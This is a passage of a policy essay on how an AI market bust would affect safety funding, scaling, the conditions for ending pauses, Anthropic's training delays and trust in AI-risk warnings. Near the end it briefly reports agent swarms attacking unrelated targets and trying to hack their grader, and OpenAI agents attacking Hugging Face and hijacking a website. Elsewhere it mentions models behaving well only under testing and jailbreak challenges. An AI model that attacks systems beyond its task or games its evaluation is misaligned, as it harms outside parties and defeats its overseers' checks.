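Nonprofits and universities that rely on donations do much of the safety research. Benjamin Todd warned in 2024 that a crash in AI stocks would reduce these donations, because many donors got rich from technology companies. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, appeared to still own shares in Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Other investments would probably fall at the same time, so a donor's wealth might halve.

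When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, a fund financed by its founders stopped paying grants, including some for AI safety. Todd expected an AI crash to cause a milder funding shortage than the FTX collapse did. He also pointed out that cuts hurt morale, which can set off disputes and make a financial problem worse.

By late 2026 this dependence had probably grown. Anthropic's value had risen enormously, and so had the amount its founders, employees and early investors could donate. OpenAI's nonprofit parent holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares. When the company restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit announced an initial $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. How easily it can pay this depends on what those shares are worth.

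Anthropic's stock market listing in November partly offsets the danger. Private shares are hard to sell, but holders of listed shares can sell them once any restrictions expire. Donors who sell before a bust will have money to spend during it, while gifts promised in shares that donors still hold will shrink with the market.

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 60 percent in AI stocks, and gives away 5 percent of its wealth each year. If AI stocks then fall 60 percent and everything else falls 20 percent, it has $5.6 billion left. At the same rate of giving, its grants drop from $500 million a year to $280 million.

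Some donors hold AI stocks as a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the stocks will probably rise and the donors will have more money when the danger is greatest. If AI stalls, they'll have less money but more time. This makes sense for someone who thinks money is most useful in a boom.

Holding AI stocks works badly for anyone who hopes to make use of a bust. A donor who thinks the world's best chance is a long delay should want to be rich during that delay, and so should own things that hold their value when AI stocks fall. But Todd thinks AI stocks might do ten times as well as the wider market if AI transforms the economy, and a donor without them would miss most of that gain.

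Donors can also spend a larger share of their wealth in a bust. The foundation in the example could keep its grants at $500 million by giving away about 9 percent of its reduced wealth each year. Few foundations like to do this when their investments have just collapsed, but one that expected the delay to be short would have good reason to. The budgets of government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, don't depend directly on share prices, though a recession could put pressure on them too.

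### How a bust might help safety research

A bust would also lower some of the costs of safety research. Developers compete fiercely for researchers, and nonprofits can rarely match their pay. If developers laid off many people, some would take safety jobs they would have turned down a year earlier. Used chips would also cost less, which would help academics most.

Lower pay could make up for a lot of lost funding. The foundation in the example loses 44 percent of its grant budget. If researchers' pay fell by half, the remaining budget would fund 12 percent more of them than before. If pay fell by only a fifth, it would fund 30 percent fewer. Pay usually falls more slowly than share prices, so the second case seems more realistic, at least in the first year.

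Unlike the engineers Anthropic reassigned, a laid-off researcher who joins a nonprofit loses access to their former employer's unreleased models, internal tools and compute unless the company agrees to share them. This is a serious problem for work on securing or evaluating a frontier developer's own systems, but less of one for work on openly available models.

Customers might reward safety too. If new models improve more slowly, developers have to compete on something else, and businesses that let AI agents handle their money or data will pay for agents that don't misbehave. Amodei says that responsible practices sometimes help win customers and have been even more useful in recruiting. When new employees explained their choice of Anthropic to the companies they had turned down, those companies usually became more interested in the same practices.

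A bust would weaken that second mechanism. Job applicants with several offers can favor careful companies, but most people who have just been laid off will take the job they can get.

Reliability is only part of safety. Customers can see whether an agent deletes their files, so a developer that prevents this will earn more, but they can't see whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon, or whether it behaves well only because it suspects it's being tested. In a bust, developers would have good commercial reasons to keep fixing the faults that customers notice. Research on the other dangers would depend on managers willing to pay for it anyway, donors who still had money, or governments that required it.

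## What ends a market slowdown and what ends a deliberate pause

A slowdown caused by a shortage of capital ends when investors expect AI projects to earn more than the cost of capital, whether or not safety research has progressed. Nobody has to announce that this condition is met. A deliberate pause can be set to end when a safety condition is met, but somebody has to write that condition, judge whether it has been met and resist pressure to waive it. The conditions proposed so far are either vague or hard to measure.

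### When building pays again

Investors will pay for a data center if the rent they expect covers the running costs, repays the hardware and gives them a return that matches the risk. Expected rent can reach that level well before demand fully recovers. The example below uses the same kind of chips as the earlier comparison of used hardware. The chips last five years and cost $0.80 an hour to run. The prices, returns and market rents are assumptions.

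| Stage | Price per new chip | Annual return investors require | Rent needed per hour | Market rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | $50,000 | 10% | $2.57 | $3.00 |
| Bust | $50,000 | 20% | $3.05 | $2.00 |
| Recovery | $35,000 | 12% | $2.10 | $2.20 |

During the bust, a new chip would lose more than a dollar an hour, so construction stops. Then chipmakers cut prices to find buyers, lenders grow less nervous, and rising use of existing models takes up some of the idle capacity. Building becomes profitable again at a rent of $2.20 an hour, still 27 percent below the peak. Lenders that had reached their limit on AI debt can also lend again as borrowers repay old loans or the lenders write them off.

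Safety can affect this calculation indirectly, because riskier projects have lower expected returns if courts make developers pay for harm that their models cause. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that a federal AI law should leave this liability in place, and neither thinks it is enough on its own. A developer can't pay out more than it owns, so its shareholders lose the same amount whether a disaster bankrupts the company or also kills millions of people.

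### Rebound scaling

Companies that survived a bust would restart with advantages they lacked in the boom. They could buy sites that already had power cheaply, hire researchers from failed competitors and take over those competitors' customers. If they had postponed large training runs, they would also have methods they had not yet used, worth a factor of 2.2 in the earlier estimate for a one-year shortage.

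How much of the delay remains depends on how fast compute grows after capital returns. The first row below repeats the earlier estimate for a year without new chips at the start of takeoff. That estimate assumed that compute would then grow at its old rate. The other rows are inferences from Gan's equations about what happens if builders try to catch up.

| After a year without new chips, compute doubles every | End of takeoff (month 18 without the shortage) | Speed at the final milestone, compared with no shortage |
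|---|---|---|
| 6 months (the old rate) | month 25 | 25% slower |
| 4 months | month 23 to 24 | 4% slower |
| 3 months | month 22 | 16% faster |

With the fastest rebound, the shortage has much the same effect as a year-long research pause followed by an unrestrained restart. Takeoff still ends about four months later than it would have without the shortage, but developers go through its last stage faster.

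Construction could be quick enough for at least a partial rebound. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest frontier data center took about four months to build, while the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months. Sites that already had power would save more time. Chip factories are a tighter limit because they take years to build, and manufacturers would probably cancel expansions during a bust. Doubling compute every three months therefore looks unlikely after a long bust, but more plausible after a short one that leaves factories and suppliers intact.

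### Do busts speed up progress?

Some investors think a bust can be good for technology. Wilkins's *Tech Billionaires Are Quietly Rooting for AI Bubble to Collapse* describes the influence of *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation*, a 2024 book by the technology investors Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber. Hobart and Huber distinguish useful bubbles, such as the dot-com boom, from harmful ones, such as the subprime lending that led to the 2008 crisis. Both do serious economic damage when they burst, but they argue that useful bubbles accelerate technological progress. In a bubble, people finance projects that no cautious lender would fund in normal times.

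Most of that acceleration seems to come from the spending before the crash. The crash then lets new owners buy what was built at low prices and, as Wilkins notes, leaves the survivors with less competition. Survivors of an AI bust would get less useful equipment than the buyers of dot-com fiber did, because chips age faster. It is also much easier to tell useful bubbles from harmful ones afterward than when deciding whether to hope for a crash.

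If Hobart and Huber are right about AI, a bust would do less for safety than it first appears, because it would delay progress for a while and then help a few strong companies move quickly.

AI's two long funding slumps, known as AI winters, are a rough test. The first began in the 1970s, when the British and American governments cut research funding after disappointing results. The second began in the late 1980s, after the market for specialized AI computers collapsed and many companies selling expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) failed.

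Funding returned when AI programs became useful enough to pay for. In the meantime, researchers improved neural networks on small budgets, and the video game industry paid for much better graphics chips. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto used two of those chips to train AlexNet, which won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. Investment and training compute then grew very quickly.

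This looks like rebound scaling after a market slowdown, with better methods and hardware already available. But chips improved during the second AI winter because gamers were buying them. AI companies now buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so a bust today would slow hardware progress more. The bust would probably also be much shorter than the AI winters, because current models already have many paying customers.

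### What a public rescue might require

A government could end a slowdown before private investors were ready to invest again. If it guaranteed the loans in the example above and lenders then accepted a 6 percent return, a neocloud buying chips at $35,000 each would need rent of only $1.92 an hour. Building would then be profitable at the bust's rent of $2.00, even if demand didn't recover.

Governments might bail out AI developers to protect banks and pension funds, save construction jobs or stay ahead of a foreign rival. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one frontier developer failed, others would take its place. That argument is weaker if several developers and their lenders are in trouble at once.

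The US government attached strict conditions to some of its rescues in 2008 and 2009. It rejected General Motors' first recovery plan, had the chief executive replaced and took a majority stake in the reorganized company. It also limited executive pay at banks that took public money. A rescue of an AI company could require it to let outside evaluators work inside it, limit its research compute or reserve a minimum share of compute for safety research. The AI Futures Project already recommends trying a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent of compute.

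A government would have the most power to set such conditions before it paid. Afterward, a developer could try to escape them by repaying early, as several banks did in 2009, partly to avoid the limits on pay. Rules that should outlast the loan therefore need a separate law. A government that rescued developers mainly to beat China might instead require them to move faster.

### Conditions for ending a deliberate pause

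The best-known condition for ending a deliberate pause comes from a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which governments would lift only once a broad consensus of scientists held that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported in October that supporters ranged from AI scientists to members of the British royal family. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

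Both conditions would have to hold, so neither experts nor voters could end the ban alone. But the statement doesn't define a broad consensus or specify which countries' publics have to agree. This vagueness helped people with very different politics to sign, but it would become a problem as soon as a government had to apply the test.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers, ties the end of a pause more closely to its cause. If a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain work, and the other developers stop related work once notified. They study the problem, add precautions and resume when they meet set safety thresholds. These thresholds are easier to judge than a consensus about superintelligence, but the scheme can only deal with dangers that the evaluations detect.

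*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for a long halt. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is less than several existing models used. The coalition would also monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

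Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
- A cautious AI development project exists under global monitoring.

They leave the details open and expect that governments may add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

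They think the halt could last for decades. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is, so they want an agreement that can last if the problem proves difficult. World leaders could still end it early if they came to believe a shorter halt was enough.

A long halt complicates its own exit test, because researchers would have shown their methods to work only on models below the training limit, and the methods might fail on much stronger ones. Governments could reduce this problem by relaxing the limit in steps and testing the methods at each one. Finke recommends such gradual increases.

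Plan A's pause, from 2035 to 2040, comes late enough for researchers to use very capable AI for alignment work. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's main contributors, says the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of one year. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had done nothing.

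The year 2040 is part of that scenario, not an exit criterion, and Plan A would allow the pause to continue if alignment remained unsolved. But the AI Futures Project also worries about an agreement that lasts too long. An unofficial *Executive summary* quotes its view that even a well-run complete halt could plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within about a decade. The START nuclear treaties fell apart after about thirty years. The group therefore prefers to make careful progress while an agreement holds, though it accepts that a complete halt would be better if the agreement were stable and stronger AI did little to help safety research.

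A monthly risk ceiling removes the need for a single restart decision. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a rule requiring each company to keep existential risk below 1 percent a month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk in advance, and the government would average their estimates. A company could advance while its estimated risk stayed below the ceiling, and would otherwise have to slow down or add protections.

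The example ceiling is very high. The AI Futures Project compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If three companies each had a 1 percent monthly hazard for 18 months, the total hazard would be 0.54 and the probability of catastrophe 42 percent. If they took 30 months, the probability would be 59 percent. A monthly ceiling therefore doesn't limit the total risk unless the government also lowers it when development takes longer. To keep the probability below 40 percent over 30 months, each company's hazard would have to stay below about 0.57 percent a month.

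Such a ceiling can also conflict with a limit on delay. In Gan's scenario, the final model without added protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Even with all its compute in safety research, a developer would need at least 17.2 months to learn enough. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the developer would need about 34 months. But to keep its lead, the leading country must finish development within 30 months, so the government would have to give up either the ceiling or the deadline.

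If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers' loss is moderate. The policy of its kind with the smallest loss spends 7.5 months on safety, then follows the original development path with a smaller share of compute, as the replay identity allows. Under this policy, customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

### Anthropic's measures and the delay they buy

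Amodei's November 2026 essay contains both voluntary measures and proposals for legislation. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run until at least January and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

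Lotz explains that Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that legislation require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could extend substantially.

In his response to the essay, Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would slow AI. The estimates refer to two milestones. The first, the Superhuman AI Researcher from the group's forecasts, can fully automate AI research. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, can automate nearly all white-collar work and is the end point of Gan's takeoff period.

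| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities in general | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2 months |
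| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay achieves the least of Anthropic's own measures, even though it sounds the longest, because it happens only once. A waiting period applies to each new model, and each model speeds up the research behind its successors, so the waits add up over several generations.

These figures are medians of wide ranges, and they depend on generous assumptions. The one for the longest waiting period holds only if the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version only as an experiment, so the two- and four-week figures are estimates of what would happen if it kept the rule throughout takeoff.

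Even a small delay can give a developer useful practice with waiting periods, which is partly why Lifland supports the 14-day rule. He wants the waiting period required by law to be longer than 90 days. Amodei would prefer that the law also block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety improvements, because this rewards safer work. Lifland would rather it limit research compute for now, because compute is much easier to measure than safety.

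### Why exit tests can fail

Amodei says Anthropic could extend its delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." He doesn't give a numerical threshold for satisfactory progress, and Anthropic will make the decision. The nonprofits METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators inside the company with access similar to employees'. They could make a careless restart embarrassing, but that wouldn't give them the power to prevent it.

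The condition for releasing new models is more specific, because testers can measure how often a misuse classifier fails. But a good test result can still be misleading. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded on single tasks, but none found a method that worked on all ten. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

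No existing treaty provides a model to copy. Finke examined eight cases, from nuclear arms control to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found no treaty that specified what would have to be true for its restrictions to end completely. Most of them explain instead how a country can leave. Finke then graded several possible conditions for an AI agreement:

| Condition for relaxing limits | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Leaves states free to decide | Has precedent |
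|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The grades are Finke's judgments, but the trade-off is hard to avoid. A date is easy to check but has little to do with danger, whereas progress in safety matters most but experts may never agree on how to measure it.

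Finke proposes agreeing on limits now and on the exit test later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This gives experts time to learn, but it gives a country that wants to resume a reason to reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. Requiring a positive vote to resume would remove that incentive, though fewer countries might join.

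Commercial pressure makes any of these tests harder to apply honestly. A developer waiting to release a valuable model has a strong incentive to focus on passing the test rather than on the safety it is supposed to measure. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors for favorable judgments and thinks it would be difficult to build an institution that could resist the pressure.

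Investors didn't object to Anthropic's short delay. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have contributed to the rise, and a six-week delay during a boom is much easier to accept than an open-ended one. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

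A company may also resume early because it believes it is safer than its competitors. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley gives the example of a developer that sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI first and 60 percent if anyone else does. To that developer, stopping alone looks like a mistake. If every developer believes this about itself, none will stop, even though at most one can be right.

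Governments would have a less direct interest in a company's sales, but they have interests of their own. OpenAI argues that democratic governments must ultimately make the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration restricted several frontier models in the summer of 2026 with few clear rules. A government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap that applied to everyone would be harder to abuse that way.

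A pause can also fail by continuing after it has done its job. People who oppose AI for other reasons could keep adding conditions for ending it. Suppose a treaty had five conditions, each with a 70 percent chance of being met within 20 years. If the chances were independent, the chance of meeting all five in time would be only 17 percent. Some conditions would probably succeed or fail together, which would raise that chance, but each added condition would still make an exit less likely. Finke notes that someone who wanted restrictions to continue might cause AI incidents, and that if the exit required a country to join a global project, that country could block it by staying out.

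### Who can change course

Nobody controls how long a credit-induced slowdown lasts. A central bank can make borrowing cheaper, and a government can offer guarantees, but neither can make investors stay away. One wealthy investor can end the shortage for a single developer without anyone's permission.

| Kind of slowdown | Who can extend it | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-induced slowdown | Nobody directly, though a government can replace it with legal limits | Investors, or a government that provides capital |
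| One company's pause | The company | The company, at any time |
| Pause under national law | The legislature or an agency it authorizes | The same bodies, or a court |
| Pause under a treaty | The member countries together | A country that withdraws, usually after giving notice |

A government can reverse its own restrictions quickly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, then restored it. The suspension affected finished models, so the company could continue its research. A halt to research would take longer to reverse if staff had left or data center operators had committed their chips to other customers.

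Treaties are slower to end, but countries sometimes leave them. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Finke suggests requiring four months' notice to withdraw from an AI agreement, based on the fastest construction time for a frontier data center. An agreement may also weaken before anyone gives notice, because growth in compute shortens the time available to catch a cheater.

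Both kinds of slowdown can cause losses that a restart doesn't undo. In a bust, companies fail, experienced teams break up and chips age during ownership disputes. A careful developer might disappear, and people who had warned about AI might lose credibility. More companies survive a deliberate pause if customers keep paying for existing models. But people would lose years of medical and economic benefits, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead under their treaty.

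Training a dangerous model is harder to reverse than either slowdown. Once its weights are public, nobody can recall every copy. Scher and colleagues point out that even if the developer keeps the weights secret, governments would then have to control how people run models as well as how developers train them, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Governments can still end a pause that has lasted too long, but if they end it too early, they may have no way to repair the mistake.

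A government that wanted to prolong a slowdown caused by tight credit would have to pass a rule before capital returned. It could set a fixed cap on research compute slightly above what developers could afford during the slump, which would limit how much they could scale up once funding recovered. Developers would have less reason to fight a cap that didn't yet affect them, but politicians worried about lost jobs and savings might be unwilling to restrict the industry's recovery.

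## Whether a bust would discredit warnings about AI risk

A company can lose most of its market value while its models keep improving. If AI shares collapsed, though, many people would probably conclude, usually wrongly, that AI had never been powerful enough to be dangerous. That belief could make legislators less willing to restrict AI, just when a new rule might prevent rebound scaling.

A bust would be strong evidence against the warnings only if it began because models had stopped improving. The squeeze of autumn 2026 had other causes, mainly higher interest rates and lenders that already held as much AI debt as they wanted.

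### From worthless shares to harmless AI

Low profits and falling share prices would not show that AI's capabilities are limited, so a bust would not by itself discredit warnings about AI risk. But AI companies have told investors that their technology will transform the economy, and they have told governments that it may become too powerful to control. If the investments turn out to be worthless, people may dismiss both claims as hype.

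Profits depend on how much of AI's value its developers can keep. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, points out that openly available models are only a few months to a year behind the best ones. If a leading developer charged too much, competitors could buy chips and run a free model for less. AI could then transform the economy and investors could still lose their money, because most of the benefit would go to customers.

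Some AI investments have to fail even if AI succeeds, because they depend on incompatible outcomes. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht gives the example of data centers, where investors are betting both that a few countries will run AI for the whole world and that every country will need its own capacity.

Share prices also depend on interest rates. If a company's annual profit *P* grows at a steady rate *g* and investors require a return *r*, a simple estimate of its value is

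*V* = *P*/(*r* − *g*)

With a profit of $30 billion, growth of 5 percent and a required return of 8 percent, the company is worth $1 trillion. If interest rates rise and investors require 10 percent, its value falls to $600 billion. It falls just as far if competition cuts the profit to $18 billion, or if the models stop improving and investors expect growth of 3 percent instead of 5. Someone who sees only the 40 percent fall can't tell which of these happened.

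Nvidia's shares fell about 60 percent in 2022, but the fall was not a sign that AI was stalling. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

### What each kind of bust would show

A bust caused by rising interest rates would reflect the higher cost of borrowing, not the capabilities of AI. Other industries that rely on borrowing would suffer at the same time.

Weak revenue is harder to interpret. Customers might be paying little because the models are less useful than investors hoped, or because several companies offer equally good ones. If usage kept growing while prices fell, competition would be the better explanation.

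If AI models stopped improving while developers still had plenty of new chips, their methods would probably have reached a limit. That would count directly against forecasts that dangerous AI is close. A slowdown that began only after chips became scarce would be weaker evidence, because the shortage could explain it.

The table shows how much each kind of bust might change the mind of a reasonable person who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance of dangerously capable AI within five years. That starting figure and the probabilities of each bust are assumptions.

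| Cause of the bust | Chance of such a bust if dangerous AI is near | Chance if it is not | Revised chance that dangerous AI is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Weak revenue | 15% | 20% | 43% |
| Stalled capability | 5% | 30% | 14% |
| Unknown | 30% | 60% | 33% |

A bust of unknown cause is therefore some evidence that dangerous AI is further away, and people who worry about AI shouldn't dismiss it entirely. The table also leaves out the delay that the bust would cause. Benjamin Todd wrote in 2024 that a 50 percent fall in AI stocks might push back his estimate of when transformative AI would arrive by a couple of years. He didn't think it would greatly change how much effort AI safety deserved.

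Even the 14 percent chance that remains after a stall would be large for something so dangerous. Armstrong goes beyond the table, arguing that there would be no bubble if language models were a quick path to AGI. That seems too strong, because developers could fail to profit from AGI for the same reasons they could fail to profit from any other transformative AI.

### Why people might believe it anyway

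The journalist Kelsey Piper predicted in August 2024 that if superintelligence didn't arrive within a few years, people would say that AI safety had been unnecessary. In her experience, much of the public thought "AI safety" meant the belief that superintelligence was imminent. The basic argument for AI safety is older and doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. The argument is that AI able to reason as well as people is possible and would be valuable, so companies will try to build it, and that nobody yet knows how to supervise it reliably.

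Piper noted that even Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, thinks superintelligence is possible but expects it to require a different approach. If one company promised a dangerously powerful AI and failed to build it, the sensible reaction would be relief at having more time. Todd similarly predicted that year that a crash could discredit people who had warned loudly about AI as alarmists, and make new policy harder to pass for some years.

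OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which disappointed many users, was a small trial run for a bust. Marcus complained to Fortune (2025) that people had been led to expect something close to AGI. Soon afterward, Leicht reported that policymakers were already asking what GPT-5's failure meant for AI. For a magazine package on correcting AI hype, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduced interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers who were still worried.

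The disappointment didn't last, and a year later the heads of several frontier developers were publicly supporting a slowdown. But they had new models and new incidents to point to, and investors had kept paying for more chips. After a real bust, progress might be too slow to restore the experts' credibility so quickly.

Leicht thinks AI policy is more exposed to a bust than the market is. Most experts on frontier AI earned their standing by predicting that AI would advance faster than others expected. To persuade officials, they wrote memos emphasizing the most impressive test results and investment figures. Officials keep those memos, and after a bust they could use them to dismiss the experts' other advice.

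Policies against catastrophic risk are especially vulnerable to a bust because neither the right nor the left reliably supports them. In Leicht's account, many people on the right dislike regulation, while many on the left distrust the Silicon Valley idea that AI will soon be transformative. A bust would give both groups another reason to ignore the danger. It could also strengthen politicians who want to punish technology companies, which might lead to more regulation of AI but less attention to catastrophic risk.

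The risk to the experts' credibility has grown since Leicht wrote, because the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If a bust came first and 2027 passed without such a system, the public would probably remember the date without the probabilities attached to it.

Armstrong expects that after a bust, people would regard talk of AGI risk as marketing, and he blames OpenAI in particular for using the risk to create excitement. He thinks funders and journals would lose interest in alignment research, and talented young people would avoid the field. But researchers would have more time, and language models might become useful tools for alignment work.

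Among other things, he advises researchers to:

- present the ways current AI manipulates and deceives people as early examples of the alignment problem
- work more closely with specialists in AI ethics, who study present harms
- find out why language models fell short of AGI, so that they can judge the next candidate better
- criticize anyone who exaggerated the danger in order to sell a product

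Armstrong wrote before the advances of 2026, and he thought the best models were improving only slowly outside coding. That is no longer true. One reader replied that even a burst bubble might cut the training compute of the largest models in 2031 only to a third of an optimistic projection, leaving them with roughly 70 to 130 times as much as the models in use at the time of the reply. If that is right, a bust could make people stop worrying several years before the most dangerous models arrive.

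### Would advocates explain away a failed forecast?

In late 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, who thought AGI was nowhere near, predicted that many people in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of AI safety research, would refuse to learn from a bust. Bouchard expected some to reinterpret events to show they had been right all along, for example by claiming that safety measures had held AI back. Others would push back their predicted date for AGI, as Elon Musk has repeatedly done with self-driving cars.

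Bouchard's example of the first was Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within about six months. When the time came, Amodei said this was true at Anthropic and some other companies, then clarified that it was true of many teams but not everywhere.

Bouchard's own forecast has held up poorly, since AI has taken over a growing share of AI research in 2026, but the warning about excuses is still useful. Forecasters can reasonably change a date in response to evidence, but they aren't really forecasting if they would never accept any result as a failure. The AI Futures Project has a reasonable defense because it publicly graded its own scenario, which had predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and has since moved its dates earlier as well as later.

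Anthropic has postponed a training run by six weeks, which will make it more tempting to excuse a failed forecast by saying that safety measures slowed AI. A delay that short couldn't explain a forecast that was wrong by a year.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on share prices

People who never believed the forecasts could still worry about what AI has already done. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. He thinks a similar swarm could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) mentions a second case, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a public website.

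A fall in OpenAI's value wouldn't change what those agents did. Companies would keep running existing models after a bust, so incidents would probably continue, and they could become more common if developers cut the staff who monitor agents. But incidents are better evidence that current AI can escape its limits than that a future AI could take over the world, so someone could accept that the incidents are real and still dismiss warnings of a takeover as hype.

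Some warnings also come from people with little to gain from a high share price. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He is unlikely to have meant this as advertising for either company.

Existing laws would survive a crash unless legislators repealed them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. It counts developers as large if their annual revenue is above $500 million, and the leading companies would still exceed that after a severe bust. A bust would matter more for proposals that still need votes, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Companies would have less money to lobby against the bill, but its supporters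 would find it harder to argue that superintelligence was close.

After a bust, polls about AI could overstate how much concern about catastrophic risk remained. Many people worry about AI because of jobs, electricity prices or what chatbots do to children, and those worries could persist even if belief in catastrophic risk collapsed. Pollsters would have to ask about each worry separately to detect the change.

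### Burry's charge

People suspected that safety warnings were a sales pitch even without a bust. Amodei published his call to slow down on September 12, 2026, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported it. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that developers already had a strong incentive to get alignment right because customers would reject AI agents that didn't do what they asked.

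The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, replied that the calls for a slowdown were self-serving. Griffing (2026), in *‘Big Short’ Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic*, lists his four reasons:

1. Language models aren't AI and won't become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down.
2. Competitors are catching up fast, and a slowdown helps the companies already in front.
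3. Companies preparing to sell shares need hype, and calling a product dangerously powerful is hype.
4. Talk of safety is cover for weakening growth, as share sales look likely to be postponed.

The first reason is the weakest, because developers can make the software that attacked Hugging Face more capable at a faster or slower pace, whatever people call it.

Anthropic's warnings about AI risk could plausibly serve its commercial interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow everyone down. EconoTimes adds that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, because a company can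 profit from a true warning.

Investors' behavior partly fits the third reason. Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day in November when it announced its training delay, so its caution did not deter buyers. OpenAI's case fits less well, because Altman talked about danger while postponing the company's share sale.

The evidence for weakening growth is mixed. The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reported in October that Anthropic had told potential investors its revenue was growing rapidly but more slowly than before. Some slowing was inevitable, since a reader of Armstrong's article put Anthropic's revenue growth at ninefold in one year, and three more years at that rate would have multiplied revenue by 729. Anthropic went public in November as planned. Burry's explanation is more plausible for OpenAI, which later struggled to raise the money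 it wanted.

### Telling a chosen slowdown from a forced one

During a credit squeeze, a company may postpone a training run for safety reasons, for lack of money, or both. In every case it has a reason to call the decision prudent, because investors would rather hear that it is being cautious than that it is short of money. EconoTimes suggests that a joint safety pause could also be a convenient explanation for models that had stopped improving.

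What matters is whether the company would have done the same if money had been cheap. Nobody can observe that directly, but some evidence would help:

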